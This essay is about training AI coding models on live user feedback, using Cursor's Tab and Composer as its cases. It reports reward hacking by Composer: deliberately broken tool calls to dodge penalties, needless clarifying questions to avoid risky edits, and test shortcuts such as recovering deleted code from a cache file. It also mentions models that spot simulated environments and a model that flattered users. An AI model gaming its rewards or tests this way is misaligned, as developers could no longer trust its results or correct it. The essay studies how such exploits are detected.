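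Cursor had already used the method for Tab, the smaller model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and releasing a version and collecting its data takes 1.5 to 2 hours, so each cycle covers roughly 25 to 33 million requests. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain illustrate the reward with three numbers: 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when she rejects it and 0 when Tab shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing a suggestion has an expected reward of

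$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Tab therefore earns the most reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative, users accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$) and had far fewer bad ones to dismiss. A reward of zero for doing nothing encouraged useful restraint in Tab, but similar rules led to two exploits in Composer.

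### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file or run a command. At first, Cursor discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer began to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, and so avoided a negative reward.

Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt has an expected reward of −0.6, while a broken call counts as 0. Broken calls can spread even if training never rewards them, because each failed attempt makes honest attempts less likely, and some of the lost probability can go to broken calls, which are never penalised. The engineers fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. They don't say how they first noticed the problem.

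In the other exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it could lose reward for bad code but not for code it never wrote. The exploit was harder to recognise because such questions are often welcome when a request is ambiguous. Under this reward, a risky edit never became a better choice than another question, so without a change, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor caught the decline by monitoring that share and changed the reward to stabilise it.

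Meta's thumbs predictor, by contrast, undervalued clarifying questions, which made them too rare, while the other reward made them too common. A developer therefore can't reliably tell from a rise or fall in clarifying questions whether a model is exploiting its reward, and has to know what that reward overlooks.

### When a hack becomes a bug report

Jackson and colleagues argue that every attempted hack on live users in effect becomes a bug report. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, gives a related reason to prefer live training. He says a model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment and use tricks that work only there.

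The clarifying questions don't fit the claim well. A user who gets a sensible-sounding question has little reason to suspect that the model is avoiding work. She might be annoyed by the tenth one, but Cursor found the problem through a statistic rather than a user's complaint, and only because someone there was tracking how often Composer edited code.

So fast updates lead to quicker correction when the user notices the failure or the developer monitors a number that the failure changes. Users notice when code won't run, but a security hole may go undetected by both user and developer. The program works, so the user keeps the edit and the system records a success. If an attacker finds the hole a month later, the report arrives after up to 144 updates, some of which may have made similar code more common. Personal advice is even harder to monitor, because developers have fewer automatic checks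 for its effect on a marriage, for example, than for code.

Developers can also find exploits by monitoring training, without waiting for users to complain. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes training in simulated coding sessions. The team watched for unexpected behaviour and added new rewards when it appeared. At one point the model started leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at another point it stopped using any tool except the terminal.

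Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, gives more striking examples. In some training exercises, the model has to rebuild a feature that was removed from a working program, and tests check the result. In one case, the model worked out the format of a leftover cache file and recovered part of the deleted code. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the machine-readable form of a program, to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor found these shortcuts with monitoring tools that use AI agents.

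In March, Cursor's engineers argued that nothing exposes cheating in simulation. The May examples suggest this is true only when nobody inspects how the model earned its score. Real users add valuable evidence, but much of the protection Cursor credits to live use comes from the company's own monitoring.

### Longer tasks and slower feedback

Cursor's timing advantage may shrink as its models take on longer jobs. Jackson and colleagues expect users to return only every few hours, or less often. They think the feedback will be rarer but "crisper", because the user will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit.

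A finished piece of work is better evidence of quality, but it gives less information about which decisions made it good or bad. During training, Composer summarises long sessions so that it can keep working. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the final reward applies to everything the model wrote, including the summaries. A careless step in a successful session therefore gets the same credit as the steps that made the session succeed.

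Averaging over many sessions can correct this, but slowly. Suppose a bad step lowers the final reward by 0.01 on average, while rewards vary by about 0.5 from session to session for other reasons. A developer would need nearly 40,000 sessions with the step and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

By May, Cursor had run into this problem in practice. In its example, a model calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error message and carries on. That one error among hundreds of calls barely changes the final reward. The engineers therefore began to add feedback at the point where the model went wrong. They insert a short hint there, such as a list of the available tools, and record how it changes the model's probabilities for what to write next. They then train the model to produce those probabilities without the hint.

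This removes much of the delay for mistakes that the engineers can already recognise. It doesn't help with mistakes that nobody has identified, because somebody has to know what the hint should say. For those, the developer still depends on the final outcome or on what happens after it.

### One model for everyone

An update to a chatbot changes the answers for all its users, and so does a rollback. For example, a faulty kettle that sold 50 units a day for 200 days would reach 10,000 buyers. A faulty chatbot that served 50 million people a day for four days would reach 200 million, counting a person again for each day they returned. The developer would have withdrawn its product 50 times faster, but the chatbot would have reached a million times as many people each day. It would expose far more people to the fault, and so do more harm in total unless the harm per person were tiny.

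Comparing one seller with the whole of ChatGPT exaggerates the difference, though. It is fairer to compare ChatGPT with a market that has as many customers. Suppose 1,000 equal-sized sellers serve that market, and each has a 1% chance of running an exploit at any given time. On average, ten of them are running one, and 1% of customers face an exploit. If one developer with the same 1% chance serves everybody, either every customer faces the exploit or none does, but average exposure is still 1%, so having one model for everyone doesn't by itself increase it.

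When a model flatters everyone, millions of people have a chance to notice, and some will notice quickly, as happened with GPT‑4o. The developer can then correct the model for all users, while a marketplace has to find cheating sellers one by one. But users can't compare the model with an unaffected one from the same company, the way a shopper can compare two kettles. An error with delayed consequences may also affect everybody before anyone learns of it.

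A developer could recover some of that comparison by leaving a small, randomly chosen group of users on an older version for several months. If the newer versions led to more regret or security failures, the developer would see it as a difference between the groups. The group on the older version would miss some improvements, and the developer would need a way to measure regret or security failures other than counting thumbs ratings.

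Exploits that affect few users are the hardest to correct quickly. After GPT‑5's release, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries calculate would be 560,000 people. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused their symptoms, but it shows that a fault affecting fewer than one user in a thousand could still reach hundreds of thousands of people. The other users would see nothing wrong and might rate the update highly. OpenAI could withdraw such a model in a day, but only after noticing the fault.
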